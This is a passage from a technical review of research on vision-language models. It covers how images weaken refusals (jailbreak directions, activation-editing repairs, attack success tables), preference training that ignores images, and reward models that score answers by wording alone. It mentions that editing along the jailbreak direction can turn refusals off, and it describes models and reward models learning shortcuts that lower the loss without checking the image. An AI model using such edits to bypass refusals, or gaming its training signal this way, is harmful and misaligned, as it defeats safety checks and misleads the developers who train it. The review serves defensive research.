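In the original tests, the sample-level version of the repair cut the 7B model's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, and the 13B model's from 31.80% to 0.79%. The dataset-level version brought both rates to about 5%. Editing only layers 5 to 24 of the 7B model left the rate at 16.94%, compared with 4.32% when all 32 layers were edited, so the shift is not confined to a few middle layers. An $\alpha$ of about 1 best balanced safety and usefulness. Higher values sometimes reduced harmful answers further but made the answers less useful.

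The repaired 7B model gave unsafe answers to 4.55% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 12.73% for text alone before the repair. The edit therefore did more than cancel the image's effect, and may have made the model more cautious in general. To check for side effects, Liu and colleagues tested the model on science questions and ordinary questions about photographs, and its scores fell by about two points.

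### Does the model still perceive the harm?

Undoing the shift restores refusals, but this doesn't show whether the model had failed to detect the harm or had detected it and answered anyway.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that the image makes it harder for the model to recognize harm. They took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, in a version with neutral-sounding text and the harmful content in the picture, and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. For comparison, they made a text-only version of each request by replacing the picture with a caption. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using only the model's activations.

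In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy on the text versions and about 65% on the image versions, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on text and then applied to image inputs labeled about 70% of the harmful requests safe, along with about 95% of the harmless ones.

Zou and colleagues also measured the direction in which the image shifted the model's activations. Using the text versions of the requests, they computed the direction from the average activations for harmful requests to the average for harmless ones. The cosine similarity between the image's shift and this direction was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused.

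*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by plotting activations for the VLGuard data. Harmful and harmless instructions formed separate groups in the backbones and mostly stayed separate in the VLMs when they received only text. When images were added, the groups mixed. The paper concluded that image inputs, rather than visual training, cause the vulnerability. That is a stronger claim than a plot of activations can support, given the losses on plain text described in the previous section.

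The way they measured activations also makes this result more likely. They averaged over the words for text alone, but over the words and visual tokens together when there was an image. The visual tokens far outnumber the words of a short instruction, so VLGuard's harmful and harmless instructions for the same safe picture would have similar averages even if the model clearly distinguished their wording.

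### Recognizing harm without refusing

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model does recognize the harm but the image stops it from refusing. They object to test data in which only the picture is harmful. Building such data requires rewriting the request, so a harmful answer may be due to the new wording. Fraud and breaches of privacy are also much harder to show in a picture than a weapon is. They therefore used 7,290 requests with openly harmful text from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and 3,000 harmless requests from LLaVA's training data.

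The researchers sorted the harmful requests by whether the model had refused or answered them, and compared the activations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answered harmful requests formed a third group, distinct from both the refused requests and the harmless ones. If the image had hidden the harm from the model, they would be expected to resemble the harmless requests. The direction of greatest variation in the activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model had refused them, and the next direction separated refused requests from answered ones. Probes could distinguish the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. ShareGPT4V and InternVL-Chat-19B showed the same pattern.

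Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings, for instance that the activity was illegal. The warnings are some evidence, though limited, that the models detected harm in the requests. Wei and colleagues found them with a keyword list that includes stock phrases such as "please note that", which appear in all sorts of answers. In the paper's own example, the warning also comes after the harmful instructions, so the model may have been responding to what it had already written rather than to the request.

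The three groups are better evidence, but the harmless requests come from one dataset and the harmful ones from two others, so a probe could separate them by style or topic. This is less of a concern for the difference between refused and answered requests, because both come from the same datasets and Wei and colleagues also tested that difference by intervening on it.

They defined a jailbreak direction $d$, a vector of length one that points from the average refused request to the average answered one. With $\Delta h$ for the shift the image causes, the jailbreak-related part of that shift is its projection onto $d$:

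$$\Delta h=h(q,m)-h(q),\qquad s=\Delta h\cdot d$$

Subtracting the component $s\,d$ restored many refusals and adding a similar amount removed many, as expected if moving along $d$ is what turns a refusal into an answer. On HADES requests with a related picture and written keywords, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate was 84.9%. Removing half of the component lowered it to 46.2%, and removing all of it lowered it to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component in a random direction left it at 84.2%. Pushing refused requests along $d$ turned 67.7% to 80.1% of them into harmful answers, depending on the strength of the push, while pushes in random directions did so for at most 1.6%.

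These interventions show that the direction controls refusal, but not that the model recognized the harm. Pushing activations from "answered" toward "refused" could restore refusals whether or not the model recognized it. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between what a classifier can separate in a model's activations and what editing them can control. It also describes such edits as a possible attack on models whose internals are accessible, since the same direction can turn refusals off.

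### Explicit and implicit harm

The two explanations may both be right, for different inputs. Zou and colleagues studied implicit harm, which the model can find only in the picture, and Wei and colleagues studied explicit harm in the text. A weak model that reads text well but pictures poorly could easily miss implicit harm and recognize explicit harm. Zou and colleagues' comparison mixed the two kinds, because their captions put the picture's harmful content into words, which made the text version explicit while the image version stayed implicit. The drop from 90% to 65% may measure how badly the models of the time read pictures, and provide little evidence about requests spelled out in full.

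VLSafe belongs with the explicit cases because the harm is in the text, the pictures are harmless, and the 7B model refused nearly all of the requests when they came without an image. Since the pictures contained no harm for the model to miss, this favors explaining the blank-image effect as the model recognizing the harm but not refusing. Liu and colleagues' plots can't confirm that explanation, however, because they compare kinds of input rather than harmful and harmless requests.

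Several results don't fully fit the division. Guo and colleagues' data included harmful text with safe pictures, so the mixing they saw was not confined to implicit harm, although their averaging could have produced that mixing. Zou and colleagues also paired blank images with their text versions, which included captions, and the activations still moved toward the harmless side. An image may therefore make the model represent an explicit request as somewhat safer without completely hiding the harm. Wei and colleagues found warnings in answers to implicit requests too.

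The probes are not directly comparable either, because Wei and colleagues had about ten times as many examples as Zou and colleagues, and a probe trained on little data can miss a distinction that the model represents. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same probe on explicit and implicit versions of the same requests, with harmless requests written in the same style. The two papers still agree that the part of the shift that matters lies along a particular direction and that the rest can be left in place.

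### Comparing the repairs

Each explanation led to a repair that removes less than CMRM does. Zou and colleagues' method, ShiftDC, captions the image, computes the shift between the caption version and the image version, and removes only the part that lies along the line from harmful to harmless text. On their tests it took 0.60 seconds per answer where the unrepaired model took 0.34. Wei and colleagues' method, JRS-Rem, removes only the part along the jailbreak direction:

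$$\hat h=h(q,m)-s\,d\qquad\text{if}\quad \frac{s}{\lVert\Delta h\rVert}>0.2$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the shift and the jailbreak direction. It tended to be above 0.3 for requests the model answered harmfully and below 0.1 for harmless requests, so the threshold leaves most harmless requests untouched. Wei and colleagues calculated the direction from just 50 answered and 50 refused HADES requests, which they left out of the evaluation.

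They then compared the three repairs on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first five columns give attack success rates in percent, and the last three give scores on ordinary image tasks, where higher is better. RedTeam2K is another set of openly harmful requests.

| Version | HADES, explicit | MM-SafetyBench, explicit | RedTeam2K, explicit | HADES, implicit | MM-SafetyBench, implicit | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
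|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 60.4 | 38.3 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 19.1 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

JRS-Rem performs far better than the alternatives, and this does not seem to depend on taking the direction from HADES. Directions from the other two datasets gave attack success rates within 1.7 points of these. On LLaVA, JRS-Rem was less effective against implicit harm than explicit harm, which would make sense if the model sometimes fails to recognize what a picture shows. But that pattern did not hold generally. On implicit HADES requests, JRS-Rem cut InternVL-Chat-19B's attack success rate from 67.7% to 3.6%.

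CMRM's poor results need more caution, because Wei and colleagues were testing a competitor's method and others did not find the severe damage to ordinary abilities that they report. When Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) tested CMRM in *Two Birds, One Projection*, the MM-Vet score fell only from 41.91 to 41.11, and MME rose from 1,715 to 1,815. The safety gain in their test was also modest, with attack success on HADES falling from 39.06% to 32.30%. They attribute this to using a fixed $\alpha$, which removes too much in some cases and too little in others because the true size of the shift varies between datasets and even between requests. That might also explain why CMRM did so much better on ShareGPT4V in Wei and colleagues' tests, where it cut the success rate of explicit MM-SafetyBench attacks from 73.1% to 12.3%.

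ShiftDC's original results have a different problem, which is that they relied on keywords to identify refusals. In Zou and colleagues' tests, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a long list of expressions, including "illegal", "harmful" and even "However". Harmful answers with a warning attached, which Wei and colleagues found to be common, would therefore count as safe. Wei and colleagues instead took a majority vote of a keyword check and two judge models, which may partly explain why ShiftDC looks weaker in their table.

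Han and colleagues' own repair does away with $\alpha$. They collect the shifts that a blank image causes across many requests, find the few directions that account for most of the variation, and store these as the columns of a matrix $V$. While the model runs, they delete everything in the activation that lies along those directions:

$$\tilde h=(I-VV^{\top})\,h(q,m)$$

This reduced attack success on HADES to 5.48% and raised the MM-Vet score to 43.98. The shift had a similar direction for harmful requests and for ordinary questions about images, and strengthening it made the model worse at handling both. If that holds more widely, the image's effect on refusals is one symptom of a general mismatch between the vision encoder and the backbone. However, the formula also removes whatever the text contributed along those directions, which is harmless only if that contribution wasn't useful.

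Other run-time repairs make their edits in different places. In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) report an average 52.98% reduction in attack success on MM-SafetyBench, with little loss of helpfulness. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) applies projections to both image and text activations, on the grounds that correcting only one is too limited.

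All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so developers can use them but API customers cannot. JRS-Rem does not defend against text-only attacks. The tests of JRS-Rem and CMRM on ordinary tasks leave out harmless requests that look dangerous, which a method that pushes activations toward refusal would be most likely to mishandle.

Attacks also succeed less often on newer models. On openly harmful requests with a related picture and written keywords, Wei and colleagues measured attack success rates of 14.9% to 20.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% to 7.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rates were between 49.8% and 84.9%. They list no text-only rates for the Qwen models alongside these results, so how much the image added is unknown, but for Qwen3-VL-8B it can't have been more than seven points on any of the three test sets. JRS-Rem lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's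 rates to between 0.9% and 3.1%, and the model's ScienceQA score fell from 86.8 to 85.3.

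## Preference optimization that ignores the image

A VLM can learn from preference pairs which answers people prefer without learning to check those answers against the image. In 2024, Wang and colleagues, whose version of the DPO loss for images appears in the first section, found evidence of this by training on a preference dataset with every image removed.

### Training without the images

One experiment used Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that combines the vision encoder SigLIP with the language model Phi-2, and 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset. One copy of Bunny went through DPO with the full data, and another with the same questions and answers but no images. Both copies then answered MMHalBench's questions with the images included, and the one trained without images scored about the same or slightly better.

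Taking the images away did not lower Bunny's score, although it should have if DPO had been teaching the model to compare answers with images. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned an "unconditional preference", which depends on the question and the wording of the answers but not on the image.

The experiment leaves room for doubt because MMHalBench covers only 96 images and DPO with the full data had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of six. The similar scores could also mean that neither kind of training did much. Larger amounts of preference data didn't help DPO either, which fits both explanations.

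### How the loss can fall without the picture

Both implicit rewards in the DPO loss use the same image, so the loss doesn't measure whether a different image would change the result. If the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be longer and vaguer than the preferred ones, the model can widen the margin by favoring short, definite answers, whatever the image shows.

In a hypothetical example with $\beta=0.1$, training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 relative to the reference model and lowers the rejected answer's by 5. The implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 1 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)=0.31$, down from 0.69 at the start. If both log-probability differences stay the same when a badly damaged copy replaces the image, the model evidently wasn't using the image to choose between the answers. Its DPO loss is nevertheless as low as that of a model that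 was using the image.

### Comparing two images

The repair that Wang and colleagues proposed, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. With $m$ for the original image and $m'$ for a damaged copy, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m',q)}\right)$$

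In the example, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +5 with either image. The difference is zero, so the image loss is still 0.69, its value before training. The model can lower it only by making the same words more probable with the right image than with the damaged one. If the log-ratio with the damaged image fell to −5, the image loss would also drop to 0.31. Until then, each update gives the image comparison a larger weight (0.5) than the answer comparison (0.27).

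The full method adds the ordinary DPO loss, the image comparison and an anchor, a term that discourages the preferred answer from losing probability. (A later section covers that problem.)

Wang and colleagues damage an image by cropping it at random. They describe the best setting as "cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean the share removed or the share kept. The share kept fits better with their explanation that the result contains too little visual information. Bunny scored 2.96 on MMHalBench with this setting, 2.92 with a crop of 20% to 50%, 2.82 with a standard set of random alterations from image-recognition research, and 2.81 with an unrelated image. They suggest that an unrelated image is too easy to recognize as wrong, while the standard alterations may leave an image that fits the answer just as well.

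They then compared mDPO with DPO on Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same data and training settings. Besides MMHalBench, they used two image-description tests, Object HalBench and AMBER. For Object HalBench, the table gives the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object. AMBER also measures coverage, the share of the objects in an image that the description mentions.

| Model | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench, hallucination rate (%) | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER, hallucination rate (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) |
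|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Both models hallucinated less after mDPO, but they also mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures than after DPO. A model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong, so some of Bunny's improvement on AMBER may come from saying less. That can't be the whole explanation for LLaVA, which still mentioned slightly more of the objects than it did at the start.

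About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench came from questions with a false premise about the image, one of the benchmark's eight question types. Bunny scored 1.50 on these questions after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. One would expect this if mDPO makes the model use the image, because the wording of these questions suggests the wrong answer. But each type makes up only an eighth of a small test, and mDPO did slightly worse than DPO on two of the other types. In a separate comparison of MMHalBench answers, human experts preferred DPO's in 11% of cases and judged mDPO's as good or better in the rest.

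The image comparison also depends on the anchor more than the method's rationale suggests. Adding only the image comparison to DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.28 to 2.50, and adding only the anchor raised it to 2.36. Adding both raised it to 2.96, more than twice the combined gain from adding each separately.

### Measuring what the image contributes

A more direct way to find out whether training ignores the image is to look at the probabilities themselves. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, tracked how much more probable an answer became during training, first with the image and then with the image removed from the input:

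$$R=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)},\qquad B=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}$$

The difference between the two gains has a useful interpretation, which comes from rearranging the terms:

$$R-B=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}$$

The terms on the right are the amounts the image adds to the answer's log-probability, first after training and then before it. If $B$ is larger than $R$, the image adds less than it did before training. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a log-probability of −40 with the image and −60 without it, so the image adds 20. Training raises these to −35 and −50. The answer is now more probable both with and without the image, but the image adds only 15.

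Chen and Li observed this when they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V, a set of about 5,700 human-annotated preference pairs. Their version of DPO includes an anchor much like mDPO's. For the preferred answers, the text-only gain outpaced the gain with the image. The two gains were also nearly identical throughout visual instruction tuning, so the problem may begin before preference tuning.

This is better evidence than two similar benchmark scores, since it doesn't depend on a judge or on how much DPO improved the model. But a text-only gain isn't always a fault. Training also teaches the usual length, tone and format of good answers, which makes such answers more probable with or without the image. An answer that describes a particular image also starts out very improbable without it, so its text-only probability has more room to rise. The measurements show that much of what the model learned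 doesn't require the image, but not how much of that causes hallucinations.

Chen and Li found a weaker pattern in a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the gain with the image was further from the text-only gain. They take this as a sign that the model relies less on language alone, and suggest that this is because its vision encoder is stronger. Freezing the vision encoder of another model, LLaVA-NEXT-3B, during instruction tuning had almost no effect on the text-only gain, so they attribute the basic problem to the training objective.

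### Penalizing the text-only gain

Chen and Li's repair for DPO requires no damaged images. It adds a penalty on the probability that the model gives an answer when it has no image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}\right)=-\log\sigma(-\beta B)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the text-only gain of $B=10$ in the example above gives a penalty of 1.31, and a gain of zero gives 0.69. The penalty keeps falling as $B$ becomes negative, so it encourages the model to unlearn text-only preferences from earlier training as well as avoid new ones. The paper prints the loss with the opposite sign, which would reward text-only gain, but this is almost certainly a misprint.

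The table gives MMHalBench scores, with hallucination rates in parentheses. VLFeedback is a larger preference dataset, and the last column includes both the anchor and the penalty.

| Model and training data | DPO | DPO with anchor | DPO with anchor and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLHF-V | 2.11 (66%) | 2.42 (54%) | 2.91 (43%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, RLHF-V | 2.61 (53%) | 2.83 (46%) | 3.01 (42%) |
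| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback | 2.68 (55%) | 2.77 (47%) | 2.82 (46%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 30,000 pairs from VLFeedback | 2.80 (54%) | 3.02 (41%) | 3.05 (39%) |

The penalty helped the 7B model a lot on RLHF-V but added only 0.03 to 0.05 points on VLFeedback, where most of the improvement came from the anchor. The test had only 96 images, so differences that small are weak evidence that the penalty helped.

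A human evaluation supports the larger effect. Three annotators counted errors in descriptions of 100 photographs by versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In descriptions of similar length, they found 155 errors for the model before preference tuning, 137 after DPO and 83 after DPO with the penalty. DPO alone reduced mentions of objects that weren't there but increased nearly every other kind of error, such as wrong colors, numbers and actions. Chen and Li interpret this as the model imitating the language of the preferred answers without attending more closely to the image.

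Object HalBench gave a different ranking, with hallucinated objects in 11.0% of descriptions after plain DPO and 12.3% after the penalty. Chen and Li blame the metric, which matches object words, because a model can improve its score by repeatedly mentioning a few obvious objects. Repetition could lower the hallucination rate per object mentioned, but it's a less convincing explanation for the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object, because it doesn't remove that object from the description.

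On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, preference tuning lowered the MMHalBench score both with and without the penalty. The model scored 3.28 before training, 2.98 after DPO and 3.07 with the penalty. Its hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 52.8% to 30.3% after DPO and 28.3% with the penalty, but coverage also fell, from 69.5% to about 58%. Chen and Li point out that Qwen's developers had already trained the model extensively on preferences, including with DPO. For such a model, the choice of loss may matter less than whether more training on these data helps at all.

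### Shortcuts in the damaged images

Comparing images prevents the model from relying on words alone, but it may introduce another shortcut. The model could learn to assign a lower probability to any detailed answer when the picture looks cropped, blurred or artificial. This would lower the image loss without the model checking whether the answer describes the picture. Chen and Li's penalty has a similar weakness, because a missing image is even easier to detect than a damaged one.

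Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, tried to remove such cues by editing a single detail in each picture. A vision-language model chose the detail, an image editor changed it, and the first model checked the result and adjusted the matching answer. This produced 19,453 edited examples. The edited pictures had an average similarity to the originals of 94.7, measured with the image-matching model CLIP, compared with 72.9 for pictures generated from text.

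Deng and colleagues tested both kinds of picture on two VLMs, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision. With edited pictures, mDPO's average over five benchmarks rose from 61.64 to 62.02 on the first model and from 65.70 to 66.24 on the second. These gains are small, and they aren't specific to methods that compare images. Plain DPO, which never compares an answer across two pictures, gained 1.11 points on LLaVA-OneVision, about twice as much as mDPO. The new examples also contain answers that differ in only a few words, which may explain the improvement. The models had more trouble learning the edited pairs, so a shortcut in the easier pairs is plausible but not demonstrated. A stronger test would separately vary how damaged the picture is and how well it matches the answer, for instance by damaging parts of the picture that the answer doesn't mention.

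Training with damaged images can also penalize true statements. Suppose an answer mentions a table and a sink, and the damage hides only the sink. The image loss lowers the probability of the whole answer under the damaged image, including the correct words about the table. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *HII-DPO* that this makes models reluctant to give details and erodes useful knowledge from earlier training. In their tests, mDPO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, from 58.2% to 47.3%, and the 13B model's from 61.2% to 55.7%.

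That loss is larger than Wang and colleagues' hallucination tests could reveal, but another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that comparing images doesn't have to reduce accuracy so much. They took SENTINEL, a method that trains on individual correct and hallucinated sentences, and added image comparisons in which they had masked a single object. TextVQA accuracy fell only from 58.2% to 57.5%. On a test of about 800 pictures with a typical object masked, the share of descriptions that still mentioned the object dropped from 38.8% to 8.6%. So mDPO's loss on TextVQA may come mostly from damaging the images more crudely, or from its training data and settings.

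Yang and colleagues' method, HII-DPO, avoids the image comparison. It starts with pictures in which an object, such as the sink in a kitchen, has been masked but the model still mentions it in at least five of ten descriptions. Both sentences in a preference pair follow the same opening text, but the preferred one is true of the masked picture and the other mentions something absent from it. This reduced the share of descriptions with hallucinations on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.0% and left TextVQA accuracy at 58.2%.

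However, HII-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss on pictures that always lack the typical object, such as a kitchen without a sink. A model could therefore do well in training by mentioning sinks less often in all kitchens, which is again a preference that ignores the image. The main results don't include object coverage, which would help detect this.

### Pairs that words alone cannot separate

Another approach is to choose pairs for which ignoring the image can't pay off. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, take two similar photographs and one question, and find a good answer for each photograph. The good answer for one then serves as the rejected answer for the other. With $y$ for the first photograph's answer, $y'$ for the second's, and $r$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

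$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(m,q,y)-r(m,q,y')\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(m',q,y')-r(m',q,y)\big)$$

A short calculation shows why words alone are not enough. If the model ignores the image, the reward of each answer is the same for both photographs. Let $d$ be the reward of $y$ minus the reward of $y'$. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)=\log\big(2+e^{d}+e^{-d}\big)\ge\log 4\approx 1.39$$

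This loss is lowest, at 1.39, when $d=0$, which is also its value before training. Any preference based only on words raises it. Because both pictures are ordinary photographs, the model can't succeed by detecting image damage either. It may still rely on a coarse difference between the two scenes, so they need to be similar.

This design also answers a theoretical objection to mDPO. DPO's normalizing term $Z$ cancels only when both rewards are for the same input. mDPO's image loss compares rewards for different inputs, so a term $\beta\log\big[Z(m,q)/Z(m',q)\big]$ should remain, but mDPO leaves it out. Liu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both argue that omitting it distorts training, because the missing term shifts the target by a different, unknown amount for each example.

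How much the missing term matters in practice is uncertain. Deng and colleagues found that training on image comparisons alone scored 1.97 points lower than ordinary DPO with generated images and 0.56 points lower with edited ones. But that test also changed what the model had to compare, so we can't confidently attribute the whole difference to the missing term. A loss may also work well without following exactly from DPO's derivation, and mDPO had a higher average than DPO in all four of their comparisons of the complete methods.

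Their own method, IC-VCO, puts both pictures into one prompt and tells the model which one to answer about. The two answers then share an input, so $Z$ cancels. With edited pictures, IC-VCO averaged 63.35 on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, compared with 62.02 for mDPO, 60.40 for DPO and 59.14 for the original model. On LLaVA-OneVision, its lead over mDPO was only 0.58 points. IC-VCO was weakest on spatial and other relations between objects. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score on AMBER's relation questions fell from 74.51 to 70.47, possibly because only 828 of the edits changed a relation.

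*Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) also trains on pairs of images that differ only slightly. In Deng and colleagues' tests, it did slightly better than mDPO on LLaVA-OneVision but worse on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave.

### Do the repairs hold up in other tests?

Several of these studies retrained mDPO and DPO to compare them with their own methods. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each correct image with three different wrong ones instead of a single damaged copy. It selects the wrong images to cover different kinds of mismatch, such as a different object or setting. The table gives MMHalBench scores, with hallucination rates in parentheses.

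| Study and model | Before | DPO | mDPO | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.26 (56.2%) | 2.44 (49.0%) | 2.71 (50.0%) | 2.89 (42.7%) |
| Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.16 (59.4%) | 2.65 (45.8%) | 2.93 (43.8%) | 3.01 (39.6%) |
| Li and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.78 (51.0%) | 3.29 (37.5%) | 2.99 (49.8%) | 3.51 (32.3%) |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.20 (22.3%) | 4.50 (18.8%) | 4.47 (21.3%) | 4.61 (13.5%) |
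| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.61 (18.1%) | 4.92 (11.5%) | 5.01 (14.9%) | 5.05 (11.5%) |

In four of these five comparisons, models trained with mDPO had a higher hallucination rate than those trained with plain DPO, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues kept mDPO's original settings, including $\beta=0.1$, but used 0.5 for their own method, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap in their tests. Liu and colleagues used the same data and settings for plain DPO, mDPO and their own method. Plain DPO did best on Object HalBench, where the 7B model hallucinated in 12.9% of its descriptions after plain DPO, 19.9% after mDPO and 19.5% after their own method. They suspect that their training data, which relied on automatic captions, contained errors about small details, but this doesn't explain why plain DPO did better on the same data.

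Scores from different studies are not comparable. Before any preference tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score ranged from 2.07 to 2.78 across studies, a wider spread than many of the reported gains. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, while Wang and colleagues used GPT-4. DPO on RLHF-V raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score in Li and colleagues' tests but lowered it in Chen and Li's.

Studies also disagree about which contrast images work best. Wang and colleagues got their best results from crops, but Liu and colleagues found that similar photographs, noisy copies and generated pictures all worked better than crops or black images. In Li and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, three random photographs scored 3.42, above DPO's 3.29 and not far below the 3.51 from carefully chosen ones.

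The evidence that DPO makes too little use of the image is stronger than the evidence for mDPO's fix. The claim about DPO follows from its loss and agrees with Chen and Li's measurements. The benefit of comparing images varies with the contrast image, the training data and the benchmark, and the largest gains come from studies in which researchers tested their own methods.

### From hallucination to safety

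These experiments measured hallucination and general ability, so they don't establish how often preference tuning for safety ignores the image. The loss leaves the same opening, and safety pairs may be even easier to separate by their words, since a refusal looks very different from an answer that complies. If the refusal is the better answer in every pair, a model can lower the DPO loss by making refusals more probable for all pictures. (The next section covers the same shortcut in reward models.)

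A model can rightly ignore the image when the text fully spells out the harm, because it should refuse regardless of the picture. The image matters when the right response depends on it, as with a question about mixing two liquids whose labels are visible only in the photograph. Liu and colleagues' design could be applied to safety by pairing such a question with two photographs, one that calls for a refusal and one that calls for an answer. A model that ignored the photographs could not get its loss below 1.39. Chen and Li's measurement would also apply directly, by comparing how much more probable the refusal becomes with the photograph and without it.

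## Reward models that judge answers without the image

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a VLM or to pick the best of several answers. If the reward model has learned to score answers by their wording, both uses favor answers with that wording over answers that match the image. DPO showed a similar weakness, working about as well without images as with them. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested separate reward models for this weakness, using datasets the models had not been trained on.

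### Three datasets, nine tests

Li and colleagues built the reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, and trained the models with the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section. A reward model gets a pair right when it scores the preferred answer higher, so random guessing has 50% accuracy.

The three preference datasets all contain questions about images and requests for descriptions, but their makers produced the preferences in different ways. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four answers to each question. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers. POVID's makers inserted errors into good answers and used the results as the rejected answers. Li and colleagues trained one reward model on each dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from all three.

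Accuracy (%):

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% when the training and test data came from the same dataset and 68.1% when they didn't. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID test data but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. A model trained on 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 training questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on all of them.

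### Accuracy without the image

A drop in performance on unfamiliar data could have many causes, so the researchers also removed the images during training, testing or both. These results are for models tested on the dataset they were trained on.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
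| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The last row shows that even models trained with images hardly needed them. In all three datasets, models can use a text-only shortcut, because the words of the question and answers predict the label almost as well as the words and image together.

As with DPO, a reward model can reasonably learn from the text, for example to prefer clear or complete answers. But that preference should carry over to other datasets, where the text-only reward models also did poorly.

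### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

To estimate how much the full reward models depend on the shortcut, Li and colleagues defined a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation:

1. Train two reward models from the same starting weights on the same dataset, one with images and one without.
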